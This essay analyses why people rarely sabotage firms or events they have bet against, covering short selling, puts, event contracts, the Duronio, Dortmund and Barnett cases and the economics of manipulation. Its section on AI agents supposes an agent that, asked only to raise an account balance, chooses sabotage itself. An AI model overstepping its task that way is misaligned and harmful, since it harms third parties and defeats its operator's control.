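# Why people rarely sabotage what they bet against, and whether the same restraints hold for AI agents

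## The puzzle and the terms needed to study it

Sabotage for profit means causing harm, or some other outcome, in order to win a bet, trade or insurance claim that pays if it happens. For example, a trader can take a position that gains when a firm's shares fall, and then burn down a factory, poison a product or kill a senior manager. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has long advocated betting markets as forecasting tools, observed in *Market Sabotage is Rare*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that such sabotage "almost never happens". He found a few attempts, including a logic bomb (hidden destructive code) in a brokerage's computers and the poisoning of a chief executive, and the culprits in both were caught. The closest he found to a success was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in cases where the attackers had sold the firm's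 stock beforehand. He concluded that success is rare and seems to need someone who can trade with their own money, do the harm in person and feel fairly safe from detection.

That blog post covers only a handful of cases, so it can't show how often sabotage happens. Readers replied on Overcoming Bias that a search for blatant crimes will miss sabotage that nobody recognised as a crime. One of them put the burden of proof on Hanson, arguing that where an incentive exists, we should presume that some people act on it. This objection is stronger against the claim that such sabotage never happens than against the claim that it is rare. Anyone with a brokerage account can acquire the incentive in a few minutes, so there would have to be a very large number of hidden cases to resolve the puzzle.

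### Bets that pay when something goes wrong

Short selling is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Someone who borrows 100 shares, sells them at $50 and buys them back at $30 makes $2,000 before fees. If the price rises instead, the seller must still buy shares to return, at whatever price they have reached, so the loss has no fixed limit.

A put option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. If a put to sell one share at $50 costs $2, its buyer makes $18 if the share drops to $30 and can never lose more than the $2. Puts are the stronger instrument for a would-be saboteur with little money, because $5,000 spent on them would make $45,000 from the same fall.

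An event contract is a prediction-market bet that pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. A $1 contract bought at 20 cents makes 80 cents if the event happens and loses 20 cents if it does not. Traders read the price as a rough probability, here 20 percent. Each contract needs a settlement source, which is the measurement, report or ruling that decides who wins. A saboteur who has shorted a firm's shares profits only if investors mark them down after the harm, whereas one who holds an event contract is paid as soon as the settlement source records the event, which need not be harmful.

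Hanson expects less sabotage in prediction markets than in stock markets where people have comparable power over the outcome, because far less money is at stake. He makes an exception for events much easier to influence than a firm's share price. But the sums have grown. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that by 2026 the two best-known platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, handled billions of dollars a month, with sports making up roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume. These totals matter less to a saboteur than how much one person can win on one contract.

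### Four acts that people confuse

Suppose a trader has shorted a drug maker's shares. If she contaminates a batch of its medicine, she has caused the outcome she bet on. If she works in its laboratory, learns that a batch is already contaminated and sells more shares before the announcement, she has traded on secret knowledge. If she publishes a report alleging contamination, whether true or false, she has spread a claim. If she sells so heavily that she frightens other investors, she has moved the price without affecting the medicine's safety.

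Economists call causing the result one bets on "outcome manipulation". Sabotage for profit is the same act, mostly in cases where the outcome hurts someone. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modelled markets that a firm might use to guide its own decisions, and derived the equilibrium amount of manipulation and its effect on prices. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das modelled a market where traders directly affect the event, but some of the people who decide it may not trade. In work of this kind, traders who cause outcomes are an ordinary hazard of market design.

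The other three acts have been studied for longer. Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, started from the general agreement that speculators can profit from insider trading or from releasing false information, both of which were illegal by then. They asked whether a speculator with no special information could also profit just by buying and selling. They concluded that this is possible if other investors think there is some chance that the speculator has such information.

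Prediction markets have the same weakness. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, place one that lowered it by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60. Other traders partly reversed the price changes, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders or with a matching market on another platform for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that prices can be manipulated, but it provides no evidence about sabotage because the experimenters tried to change only the prices, not the events being bet on.

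Observers mistake insider trading for sabotage more readily than any other act. Insider trading means trading on confidential information about an outcome, without necessarily causing it. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, over bets on the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he staked about $33,034 on Polymarket and made about $409,881. Cohen (2026) reported in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that his trial was to open on 7 December 2026.

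The case is borderline because Van Dyke allegedly helped plan and carry out the raid as well as knowing about it. But the order of events points to insider trading. According to the indictment, he became involved in the planning around 8 December 2025 and placed his first bet on 27 December. Prosecutors accuse him of misusing classified information, but they do not allege that the raid took place for the sake of the bet.

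Readers on Overcoming Bias argued over the same line using more ordinary examples. A company about to open a shop beside a competitor could first short the competitor's shares, and a legislator could short a firm before passing a bill that will hurt it. One reader answered that insider trading "is just a different thing from sabotage". Another held that it becomes sabotage once the short seller also causes the harm. That test seems too wide, because it would count a company as a saboteur even if it was going to open the shop anyway and traded on its own plans. The better test is purpose. If the company opens the shop because of the short position, that is sabotage for profit, even though every step may be lawful.

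The distinction matters for Hanson's position because he is relaxed about insiders trading. "You want them trading," he told Fortune (2026), after Kalshi punished three candidates for betting on their own races. The usual argument is that prices become more accurate when people trade on what they know. That argument does not justify a saboteur's bet, which is informative only because of the damage he is about to do.

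### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003, the fear that bettors would bring about what they bet on helped end the Policy Analysis Market, an experiment in forecasting events in the Middle East run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to its website, as quoted in Reason, the market would offer futures contracts on the economic, civil and military prospects of eight countries, from Egypt to Turkey. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, described the design a few weeks before the controversy began. Each major country would have five securities, covering matters such as economic health and civil stability. Five more would track global quantities, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would determine each security's value when it matured.

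The website also showed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. On 29 July 2003 senators denounced the plan. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said in the Congressional Record's *Trading in Death* (2003) that it could give people a reason to commit terrorism. His premise, "Most traders try to influence their investments," was the opposite of what Hanson later claimed. Critics of prediction markets call his concern the "assassination market" worry, after the idea of a market in which anyone can bet on a person's death and then kill them to collect.

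The Pentagon cancelled the project within a day. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) write in *Prediction Markets* that nobody wanted to spend political capital defending a tiny programme. An offshore betting exchange promptly listed a contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, whose office at DARPA was responsible for the project, lost his post by a set date.

Defenders replied that the senators had misread the website. Hanson (2007) wrote in *The Policy Analysis Market* that the offending examples took up less than 2 percent of two sample screens in the background of a page. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have let traders bet on where or when terrorists would strike. On this account, an attacker could not have bought a contract on his own attack.

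The designers' own description weakens that reply. One of the five global securities was "deaths from terrorism", a total that a large enough attack would raise. Polk and colleagues also planned "special event" securities on near-term yes-or-no questions, which traders would nominate and the market's staff would approve or reject. Only the staff's judgement kept individual attacks off the list. Traders would have been anonymous to everyone except the bank holding their funds. That bank's records may be enough for an investigator with a subpoena, and Hanson's first recommendation to anyone worried about sabotage is to make sure that courts can obtain trading records. The market never opened, so neither side learned whether anyone would have tried sabotage.

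### When sabotage pays

Daschle's argument was about motive: a bet on a disaster gives its holder a reason to want one. Whether the holder acts depends on more than that. Sabotage pays only if

qG > C + pL + S

where the letters have these meanings:

- q is the chance that the act works, meaning that it produces the outcome and the bet pays.
- G is the profit if it does.
- C is the cost of the attempt, including tools, time, payments to accomplices, the risk that they fail or talk, and whatever the trader can expect to lose on the bet if the act does not work.
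- p is the chance of being caught.
- L is the loss if caught: prison, fines, forfeited winnings, a career.
- S is the cost in conscience and in standing with other people.

The products qG and pL are averages over the possible outcomes. G is multiplied by q because the gain arrives only if the act works, and L is multiplied by p because the penalty applies only if the saboteur is caught. Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and L its severity. C and S have no multiplier because the saboteur bears them whatever happens. Someone who fears prison more than the odds warrant will give up sooner than the inequality implies, and someone who enjoys risk will give up later.

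A saboteur who buys the 20-cent event contract makes 80 cents if his act works, which has probability q, and loses 20 cents if it fails. His expected gain per contract is therefore 0.80q − 0.20(1 − q) = q − 0.20 dollars, the difference between the probability he can create and the one implied by the price. If the act leaves the event no likelier than the price already implied, he earns nothing on average, even before counting the cost of tools and the risk of arrest.

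Hanson's description of the successful saboteur fits these terms. Someone who trades with his own money and does the damage himself has no accomplices to pay or trust, which lowers C, and someone who feels safe from detection believes that p is small. Hanson's exception for events that are easy to influence concerns q. The inequality doesn't show which term matters most. Sabotage could be rare because the profits are usually too small, or because most people could not bring themselves to poison a stranger even for a large profit. These two explanations lead to very different predictions about what a different actor would do.

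### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading, writing code or sending messages, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task. Sabotage is a concern with AI agents because they can both place the bet and carry out the act, the two steps Hanson describes, through one computer connection. The ransomware cases that he thought came closest to success needed nobody on the premises. A reader on Overcoming Bias said that human attackers can also work remotely and are much harder to trace than an arsonist.

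The terms on the right-hand side of the inequality are all familiar from the human case. L applies to someone who has money or liberty to lose, and S applies to someone with a conscience or a reputation. What either term would mean for software is an open question.

The terms of the inequality also depend on who decides to commit the sabotage. When an operator orders an agent to sabotage a firm, a human is still weighing profit against prison, and the agent serves as a tool or an accomplice. But if the operator asks only for a higher account balance and the agent itself chooses sabotage to get it, G is whatever advances the goal the agent is pursuing. A penalty then enters the calculation only if it sets that goal back, or if training has given the agent some other reason to avoid it.

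## Documented attempts to profit from sabotage

Courts have convicted at least three people who tried to profit by harming a company and driving down its share price. Roger Duronio attacked his former employer's computers. A man German authorities identified only as Sergej W. bombed a football team's bus. Mark Barnett built bombs meant for the shelves of a chain of shops, but police arrested him before any were placed there. Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias mentions a poisoning case but names neither the victim nor the firm, so there is too little detail to compare it with these three.

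### Roger Duronio and UBS PaineWebber

Duronio was a systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber, an American brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS. He complained repeatedly about his pay. In 2002 he expected a $50,000 bonus but received $32,500, and he resigned on 22 February. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months* (2006), he went straight from the office to his broker to bet against UBS. The broker testified that Duronio was angry and said something like "God knows what I can do to get even." Another broker warned him that the bet was potentially disastrous, but Duronio insisted on betting $20,000 that the shares would plummet within days.

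The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged* (2002) describes an indictment alleging that the employee bought 318 put contracts for about $21,762, all expiring on 15 March. Each contract covered 100 shares, so every dollar by which UBS fell below the puts' strike price would have been worth $31,800 to him. He made his last trade on Friday 1 March. At 9:30 on Monday morning, his logic bomb began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers. PaineWebber spent over $3 million assessing and repairing the damage.

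UBS's share price stayed stable. Duronio had damaged a subsidiary but bet against its parent, one of the largest banks in the world, for which $3 million was trivial. He lost his whole stake, which witnesses at the trial put at $23,000.

PaineWebber reported the attack promptly and the Secret Service investigated. An expert witness testified that someone had used Duronio's own user account to create, modify and install the code, and investigators found a direct link to his home computer. They could probably have identified him without looking at his trades, but the trades added a motive and a charge of securities fraud. In July 2006 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud, and acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. In December the judge sentenced him to 97 months in federal prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution,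 more than 140 times what he had spent on the puts.

It is unclear how much the bet motivated Duronio's attack. The prosecutor blamed "misplaced vengeance and greed". According to the indictment, Duronio began building the logic bomb around November 2001, about three months before he bought any puts, so he may have intended the damage all along and added the bet later. He also wanted revenge, which he could get even if the puts expired worthless. That makes him a poor example of someone tempted into crime by a financial position.

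### The Borussia Dortmund bus

Sergej W. had no quarrel with Borussia Dortmund, the football club he targeted. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Get-Rich-Quick Scheme That Almost Killed a German Soccer Team*, written during his trial, describes a 28-year-old electrician with a steady income, no criminal past, no apparent debts and no interest in football. He testified that he got the idea while watching coverage of the 2015 attacks in Paris. He saw that French share prices had fallen even though the attackers had not aimed at anything economic, and he reasoned that attacking a particular company would lower its share price too. Dortmund was the only German football club with shares on the stock exchange.

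The Dortmund bus bomber took out a loan of tens of thousands of euros to buy put options on the club's shares, according to prosecutors cited in DW's *Dortmund bus bomb suspect wanted 'to get rich'* (2017). Reports differ on how much he spent, even when they cite the prosecutors. Chambers puts it at about €44,000 in *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*, but it was about €26,000 according to Firstpost's *German man responsible for shrapnel bomb attack on Borussia Dortmund bus* (2018). Prosecutors said he could have made up to €500,000 if the shares had fallen by one euro. That would have been a fall of about 17 percent from the pre-attack price of €5.738 reported in DW's *Police arrest Dortmund attack suspect* (2017).

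On 11 April 2017, W. bought options while at the hotel where the team was staying. That evening he set off three bombs as the team's bus left for a Champions League quarter-final against Monaco. The explosions injured a defender, Marc Bartra, and a police officer. He had left letters at the scene claiming the attack for Islamic State.

By the time the stock exchange opened the next morning, investors knew that the injuries were limited and that the club would play the match a day late. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the shares dipped by 2 percent and more than recovered before the close. They later weakened, closing at €5.395 on 20 April, after Monaco had knocked Dortmund out of the competition. This was about 6 percent below the price before the attack, roughly a third of the fall W. needed for his half million. The defeat probably explains at least part of the decline.

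Accounts of what he earned conflict. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that he sold most of the options the next day at a loss. The Local's *Man accused of bombing Dortmund football team bus admits to crime* reports that he sold them days after the attack and made €5,900. If The Local is right, he is the only one of the three who made any money from his scheme, and he made about 1 percent of what he had hoped for.

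The trade led police to W. The day after the bombing, an Austrian who traded sports shares wrote to the club's lawyer about a strange purchase of 60,000 put options. He argued that it made sense only if the buyer expected a much faster fall than a lost match would cause. The Irish Times credits W.'s bank with alerting the police. Meanwhile, because of the letters, investigators had been pursuing Islamists and detained an Iraqi man whom they soon cleared, according to Sport24's *Dortmund bus bomb suspect goes on trial* (2017). The bank's records showed that someone had placed one of the orders through the team hotel's internet connection a few hours before the explosions. Hotel staff remembered a guest who had insisted on a room overlooking the entrance. Police watched W. for a week and arrested him ten days after the attack.

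W. at first denied everything. In January 2018 he confessed, but said he had meant only to frighten people. The judge found that he had acted out of greed, had decided on the attack by October 2016 and had anticipated that people might die. In November 2018 the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reported. Prosecutors had asked for a life sentence. The court also ordered him to pay Bartra €15,000, according to MaltaToday's *Borussia Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence* (2018).

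The failure does not seem to have deterred him, and a saboteur who loses money once may conclude that he chose the wrong company. He testified that he had wondered whether to "try it one more time". According to DW's *Borussia Dortmund suspect may have planned more attacks* (2017), investigators found that he had searched for the shares of cable-car operators, which the indictment described as a hunt for a new target.

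### Mark Barnett and Target

Barnett, who lived in Ocala, Florida, planned to bomb Target stores and then buy the retailer's shares. He expected the price to plunge after the attack and later recover. *Convicted Sex Offender Sentenced to 40 Years for Plot to Bomb Target Stores*, from the federal firearms and explosives agency ATF, mentions no trades by Barnett, though investigators found articles about stock options when they searched his house and devices.

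Barnett's trades would have been harder to spot than those in the other two cases. W.'s purchase stood out because he made it just before the explosions, when nobody else had a reason to expect a fall. Barnett would have bought after the news, along with honest investors who thought the market had overreacted. But he needed the price to fall and then recover. If he bought ordinary shares, he would also have needed far more money than a buyer of options to make the same profit.

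Barnett's plan failed because he did not want to plant the bombs himself. He built at least ten and offered another man $10,000 to leave them in stores from New York to Florida. He told the man that if someone had to die for him to make money, "so be it." The man was a confidential informant and promptly gave the bombs to the authorities. Police arrested Barnett on 14 February 2017. A federal jury convicted him in July 2018 of attempted arson and of making and possessing unregistered destructive devices, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years.

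He received the longest sentence of the three, although he had injured nobody. This may be partly because he had earlier convictions for sexual assault, kidnapping and grand theft, and had been on conditional release from a Florida prison since 2013. The three men committed different crimes under two legal systems, and only Duronio's conviction included a securities offence, so their sentences are a poor guide to how severely courts punish the financial motive.

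### Working backwards from suspicious trades

In Dortmund the trade attracted attention before anyone knew who had made it. Researchers and investigators can likewise search for sabotage by looking for unusual bets and asking who placed them. The best-known search of this kind followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, looked for trades that had profited from prior knowledge of the attacks and found none. Suspicion persisted after the inquiry. One reader of Hanson's post offered the shorting of United and American Airlines as a counterexample, and another replied that nobody who knew of the attacks in advance had made those trades.

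The Commission's finding matters because the attackers could move share prices far more than Duronio or W. could. But they also had reasons for the attacks that were unrelated to money. If they did not trade, that is weak evidence of what people who want money would do.

*Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) tested whether traders buy more put options on a firm in the period before it announces a data breach. The Identity Theft Resource Center, which compiles public reports of breaches, had listed 4,580 from 2010 to 2015. Mitts and Talley matched 145 of these to publicly traded companies. They dropped firms with too few comparable companies in the same industry, and many smaller companies had too little options trading to study. That left 46 breaches for the main test, with 3,319 observations of firms that had not announced a breach.

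A large or troubled firm may attract put buyers whether or not anyone has hacked it, so Mitts and Talley used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each firm was to be in the breached group, given its industry, market value, assets, income and liabilities, and then compared breached firms with unbreached ones that had similar scores. They measured open interest (the number of put contracts outstanding) and volume (the number traded).

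In the two months before the announcement, open interest was about 1.4 to 2.1 times as high for the breached firms as for the matched firms (0.36 to 0.75 log points higher), depending on which characteristics were used for matching. Volume was about 1.7 to 3.6 times as high (0.53 to 1.28 log points higher), but the difference was not statistically significant when the matching used few characteristics.

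The matching may have missed some differences between firms, so Mitts and Talley also compared each firm with its own past. They measured how much put trading changed between an earlier period, sixteen to eight months before the announcement, and the final eight months, and checked whether the change was larger at breached firms. With 51 breaches, the extra change was 0.26 to 0.32 log points for open interest and 0.23 to 0.36 for volume.

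This second test is less convincing for volume than for open interest. The gap in volume seems to come from a decline at the comparison firms, whereas the theory predicts a rise at the breached ones. Mitts and Talley also chose the eight-month cutoff partly because the two groups visibly diverged around then, although other cutoffs gave results in the same direction. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that some people trade on breaches before the public hears of them.

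The data record the number of contracts but not who owned them. A hacker who had broken into a firm would buy the same puts as an employee who had discovered the break-in, or a friend of either one who had been told about it. Mitts and Talley acknowledge that trading by employees or managers could produce the same pattern. An employee who trades on a breach that someone else caused is committing insider trading rather than sabotage.

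Other early traders may have found a weakness without stealing anything. In 2016 MedSec, a security start-up, said it had discovered a serious flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. It took the finding to Muddy Waters, a short-selling hedge fund, which shorted St. Jude's shares and then published the flaw. The share price fell by about 8 percent. Mitts and Talley argue that such traders do harm because publishing a flaw helps less skilled attackers exploit it. Even so, Muddy Waters made its money by spreading a claim about a product, and the flaw existed before the fund traded.

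Even proof that hackers had bought the puts would not show why they hacked the firms. Someone who steals card numbers to sell, and also buys a few puts, would have stolen the numbers anyway. Mitts and Talley give a reason why some hackers might hack mainly for the trade, because selling stolen data is almost always a crime in itself, whereas trading shares looks like ordinary business. They warn that trading profits could subsidise hacking and give people a reason to break into firms they would otherwise leave alone. Their data can't show whether this has happened.

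Ransomware gives an attacker more control over the timing than ordinary data theft. Hanson counts threats as well as attacks among his ransomware cases. A ransom demand is awkward to combine with a short sale, because a short seller needs investors to hear about the attack, while a firm that pays a ransom often hopes to keep it quiet. The combination works best as a threat, since a victim who refuses to pay can expect the attackers to publicise the breach and profit from the short sale. Hanson gives no figures for how often anyone has tried this or what they earned.

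### How many cases go unseen

The three convictions partly support the readers who warned Hanson about hidden cases, because a list made from court records can contain only people whom the police caught. The cases of Duronio, W. and Barnett therefore don't show that saboteurs always get caught. Records would list a successful saboteur's fire as an accident, and his poisoning as the work of a lunatic. W. tried to have his attack blamed on terrorists by using fake letters from Islamic State. If he had bought his options more discreetly, the police might have gone on looking for a terrorist.

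Some of the cases that police solve are also hard to find in court records. A search for securities-fraud convictions would find Duronio but miss both bombers, because prosecutors charged W. with attempted murder and Barnett with arson and explosives offences. If a murderer confesses quickly, he may never be asked about his trades.

If the authorities uncover one case in ten, the three known cases imply about thirty in all. If they uncover one in a hundred, the total is about three hundred, or some twenty a year over the fifteen years from Duronio's attack to W.'s. That would be a serious crime problem, but still a tiny number compared with the people who could have bought a put option in those years. These rough estimates assume that all saboteurs are equally likely to be caught. Careful ones may almost never be caught, and in that case we can't estimate their number from the careless ones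 in the court records.

A better reply to Hanson's readers is that a saboteur who trades in shares can hide his motive but not the harm, because investors have to hear about it before the price will fall. Any undetected cases must therefore be public misfortunes at listed companies that everyone has blamed on something else. Bombings and poisonings of that kind are uncommon, and the police investigate them hard, so there are unlikely to be many hidden violent cases. Hidden sabotage could be more common among fires and industrial accidents, since investigators may have no reason to suspect a crime.

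The reply is weakest for computer attacks. Breaches are frequent, the culprit may be in another country, and Mitts and Talley found signs of early trading around them. Undetected cases of sabotage for profit, if there are many, are most likely to be computer attacks. The claim that such sabotage is rare is therefore well supported for violence against companies but much less certain for hacking.

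Unproven accusations can also inflate the count of sabotage cases, because companies targeted by short sellers have a strong motive to accuse them of wrongdoing. In 2018 Elon Musk alleged that short sellers had hired people to sabotage robots at Tesla's factory in California, but Bloomberg Businessweek noted that there was no proof.

### What the known offenders had in common

None of the three seems to have been a professional trader, and all had simple ideas about how prices respond to bad news. Duronio expected a computer failure at a subsidiary to sink a global bank's share price. W. expected a football club's shares to fall as the French stock market had after a massacre, but investors were no longer worried about his attack by the end of the next day's trading. Barnett's theory was never tested. All three were far less sophisticated than the saboteur senators feared in 2003.

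Their motives and backgrounds were less alike. Duronio was furious with his employer, whereas W. seems to have had no feelings about Borussia Dortmund. Barnett had a long record of violent crime, while W. had none. Only Duronio had special access to his target. An employer or broker could learn little from these three men about what a typical saboteur is like.

Duronio, W. and Barnett all had trouble distancing themselves from the harm. Duronio and W. did everything themselves, which fits Hanson's description of the saboteur who might succeed, but each left a trail from his own computer. Barnett tried to use an intermediary, who turned him in.

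Duronio and W. also had opposite problems with the size of their targets. UBS was so large that a $22,000 bet would hardly have stood out, but it was too large for the attack to move its share price. Borussia Dortmund was more vulnerable to a single attack because it depended on a couple of dozen players who travelled in one bus, but its options traded so thinly that a stranger in Austria noticed the purchase within a day.

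## When causing the outcome would pay

Prison and conscience matter to a saboteur only if the bet is expected to earn more than the act itself costs. The expected earnings, qG in the inequality, are usually surprisingly small for most people.

### The bicycle rack

Suppose a park's bicycle rack isn't bolted down, and stealing it would cost a thief $1,000, counting effort and legal risk. A contract pays $1 if someone steals the rack on a particular day. Such thefts are rare, so the contract trades at one cent.

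Each contract makes its buyer 99 cents if the rack disappears. A thief who is sure of success (q = 1) breaks even at 1,000 ÷ 0.99 = 1,010.1 contracts, so he needs 1,011 to make a profit. He stakes only about $10 and need not have any use for a bicycle rack.

This assumes somebody will sell him all 1,011 contracts at one cent. In practice, he uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. If the price rises by one cent for every 50 contracts he buys, he needs about 1,142. They cost him about $142, and he pays 24 cents for the last one. If the price rises by one cent for every 20 contracts, the theft can't pay, because even if he bought every contract on offer below a dollar, he would make only $980.

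A market's depth, or liquidity, is the amount someone can buy without moving the price much. In *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, the pseudonymous blogger Lsusr explains a rule about liquidity using a bet on whether he would publish a post the next day. If he would change his plans for $500, the market forecasts properly as long as its liquidity is below $500. Above that, he can profit by deciding the result himself, or another trader can profit by bribing him. This is a problem for prediction markets because deeper markets usually forecast better.

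A seller who suspects that the buyer is a thief should ask for much more than one cent a contract, because selling 1,011 contracts at that price brings in $10.11 and leaves the seller owing $1,011 if the rack is stolen. Since the sellers lose whatever the thief wins, they could also spend a few dollars on bolts to secure the rack, but they would have to learn of the danger in time and agree on who pays. A seller who wants the rack gone might instead offer plenty of contracts at one cent, creating a reward that any thief can claim by buying them and stealing the rack. An assassination market would work the same way.

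### Duronio's break-even price

Damaging UBS would make Duronio money only if its share price fell far enough before his put options expired. He had paid $21,762, or about 68 cents a share, for the right to sell 31,800 UBS shares. The average price at which he could sell them was $42.91, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Ex-IT worker charged with sabotage* (2002). If he held the puts until they expired, he would break even at a share price of about $42.23.

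UBS shares never fell below $45 that month. From $45, they would have had to fall another 6 percent for him to recover his stake, and more than 7 percent, to about $41.68, for him to make the $17,500 missing from his bonus.

He could have sold the puts early at a profit if frightened investors had bid up their price. But investors had nothing to react to before the puts expired, eleven days after the attack. The Computer Crime Research Center notes that UBS did not make the attack public at the time, and in CBS News' *'Logic Bomb' Dropped On Brokerage*, a company spokesman said that backup systems had prevented any interruption of business.

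Publicity alone would probably not have made the bet profitable. A $3 million repair bill is 0.006 percent of the value of a $50 billion bank, or about a quarter of a cent on a $45 share.

### How far share prices fall after an incident

A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn over many years. One repair bill hardly changes that, unless it suggests that customers will leave, regulators will step in or the managers are careless. Economists use event studies to measure how share prices react to news. They estimate the return a firm's shares would have had on the days around an announcement, given how the rest of the market moved, and subtract it from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

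Abnormal returns after cyberattacks are usually small. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined news reports from 2012 to 2022 and found an average of −0.89 percent. This was highly significant by the usual tests, but those tests overstate the evidence because share prices swing more than normal around such news, and the share prices of firms that suffer similar attacks tend to move together. After correcting for both problems, Maréchal and colleagues could not distinguish the average from zero.

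Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues found an even smaller effect in a large international sample. Shares fell 0.25 percent the day after an attack and recovered within about two weeks.

Maréchal and colleagues found larger losses for some kinds of incident, averaging 1.3 percent after data breaches and 5.2 percent for firms in the health sector. For data breaches in the health sector, the estimate was 7 percent, though the evidence for that figure is weak. They found no significant effect from ransomware. If investors don't react to ransomware, a short sale would add little to the ransom for the attackers Hanson thought had come closest to success.

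*The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It covers 176 incidents between 2022 and 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people, at firms in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. These firms' shares did significantly worse than the index average, and continued to do so. Part of the difference from the other studies' results must come from leaving out minor incidents. The paper also compares these firms with the average firm in the index, so if badly run firms are easier to hack, some of the underperformance would have happened anyway.

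Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, studied incidents that American companies had reported to regulators as material, meaning important to investors. Share prices fell on average, and fell further at smaller companies.

These percentages produce modest profits. Someone who has shorted $100,000 of shares makes $890 from a fall of 0.89 percent. To make $1 million from the same fall, he would have to short about $112 million.

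A put multiplies the gain from a large fall in the share price but loses money on a small one. Suppose again that someone pays $2 for a put on a $50 share. If the share drops by 7 percent, the put is worth $3.50 at expiry and its owner has made 75 percent on his money. If it drops by only 0.89 percent, the put is worth about 45 cents and he has lost more than three-quarters of his stake, even though his attack lowered the price.

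A saboteur can aim for a larger effect than the average by choosing a small firm in a sensitive industry and doing as much harm as he can. So the studies are better evidence about someone who attacks whatever firm he has access to, as Duronio did, than about someone who searches for the most fragile target. But even with a well-chosen target, a saboteur still depends on luck. If a share often moves by 2 percent on an ordinary day, unrelated good news can easily cancel the effect of a breach.

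### Depth, borrowed money and time

Someone who can't make a price fall further can still try to bet more, but the market's depth limits the size of the bet, for shares as for the bicycle rack. Duronio bet against a firm too big to hurt, while W. bet against a vulnerable firm whose options hardly traded. Many small companies have no options at all. Dealers who sell options also raise their prices when one customer keeps buying, so a saboteur pays more for each additional put. Few firms are both fragile and heavily traded, the combination that would best suit a saboteur.

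Borrowing lets a person with few savings place a large bet, as W. did with his loan. It also makes failure more expensive, because the borrower still owes the money if the puts become worthless. Short selling involves borrowing too. The broker requires cash as security, and more if the price rises. If a broker requires $50 of the trader's own money for every $100 of shares sold short, the $112 million position needs $56 million in cash. A trader who can't provide the extra cash has to buy the shares back at once, possibly before the sabotage that would have made the position profitable.

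Timing is another difficulty. Puts that last longer cost more, so a buyer with little money is drawn to ones that expire within days. But the victim may partly control when the public hears about the damage, and only those who sell quickly profit from an effect that fades in two weeks. Short positions have no expiry date, so short sellers can wait longer, though they pay fees on the borrowed shares in the meantime. Waiting would help them if the lasting underperformance in the Harvard figures is real.

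Event contracts, which pay on the event itself, avoid part of this problem. They still have deadlines, though, and some deadlines make manipulation easier. Someone betting on Bitcoin's price a few minutes from now may only need to move the price briefly.

### When the people who decide the outcome also bet

In the examples so far, one person acts on an outcome that nobody else is trying to influence. Chakraborty and Das studied what happens when two people each control part of the outcome and both may bet on it. Their model fits an experiment they had run with colleagues, in which students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors.

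The two students, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of the instructor and will each submit a rating of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). A contract pays the average of the two ratings in dollars, so it is worth $0, $0.50 or $1.

In the first stage, they trade with a market scoring rule, an automated dealer that pays traders for moving the price towards the eventual result and charges them for moving it away. Under the most common version, the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price from a to b gains ln(b/a) if the contract ends at $1 and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it ends at $0. If it ends at $0.50, the gain is the average of the two. The price starts at 0.50, and Alice trades first. Bob trades next unless he stays away, which happens with a probability π that Alice knows.

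In the second stage, Alice and Bob submit their ratings at the same time. Alice submits whatever rating makes her the most money. Bob does the same if he traded, but rates honestly if he stayed out of the market.

If Alice has pushed the price up, a rating of 1 earns her more than a rating of 0, whatever she thinks of the instructor. Bob can work this out from the price, and he has two sensible replies. He can join her by rating 1 and pushing the price to $1, or he can spoil her bet by rating 0, which makes the contract worth $0.50, and pushing the price back down to that value.

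Whether Bob earns more by joining or spoiling depends on how much profit Alice has left him. If she has moved the price to 0.70, joining earns him 0.36 and spoiling earns 0.09. At 0.90, joining earns 0.11 and spoiling earns 0.51. The two are equal at 0.80, so Alice stops there. She takes about 68 percent of the joint profit and leaves Bob 32 percent, which is just enough to get him to join without the two having to communicate.

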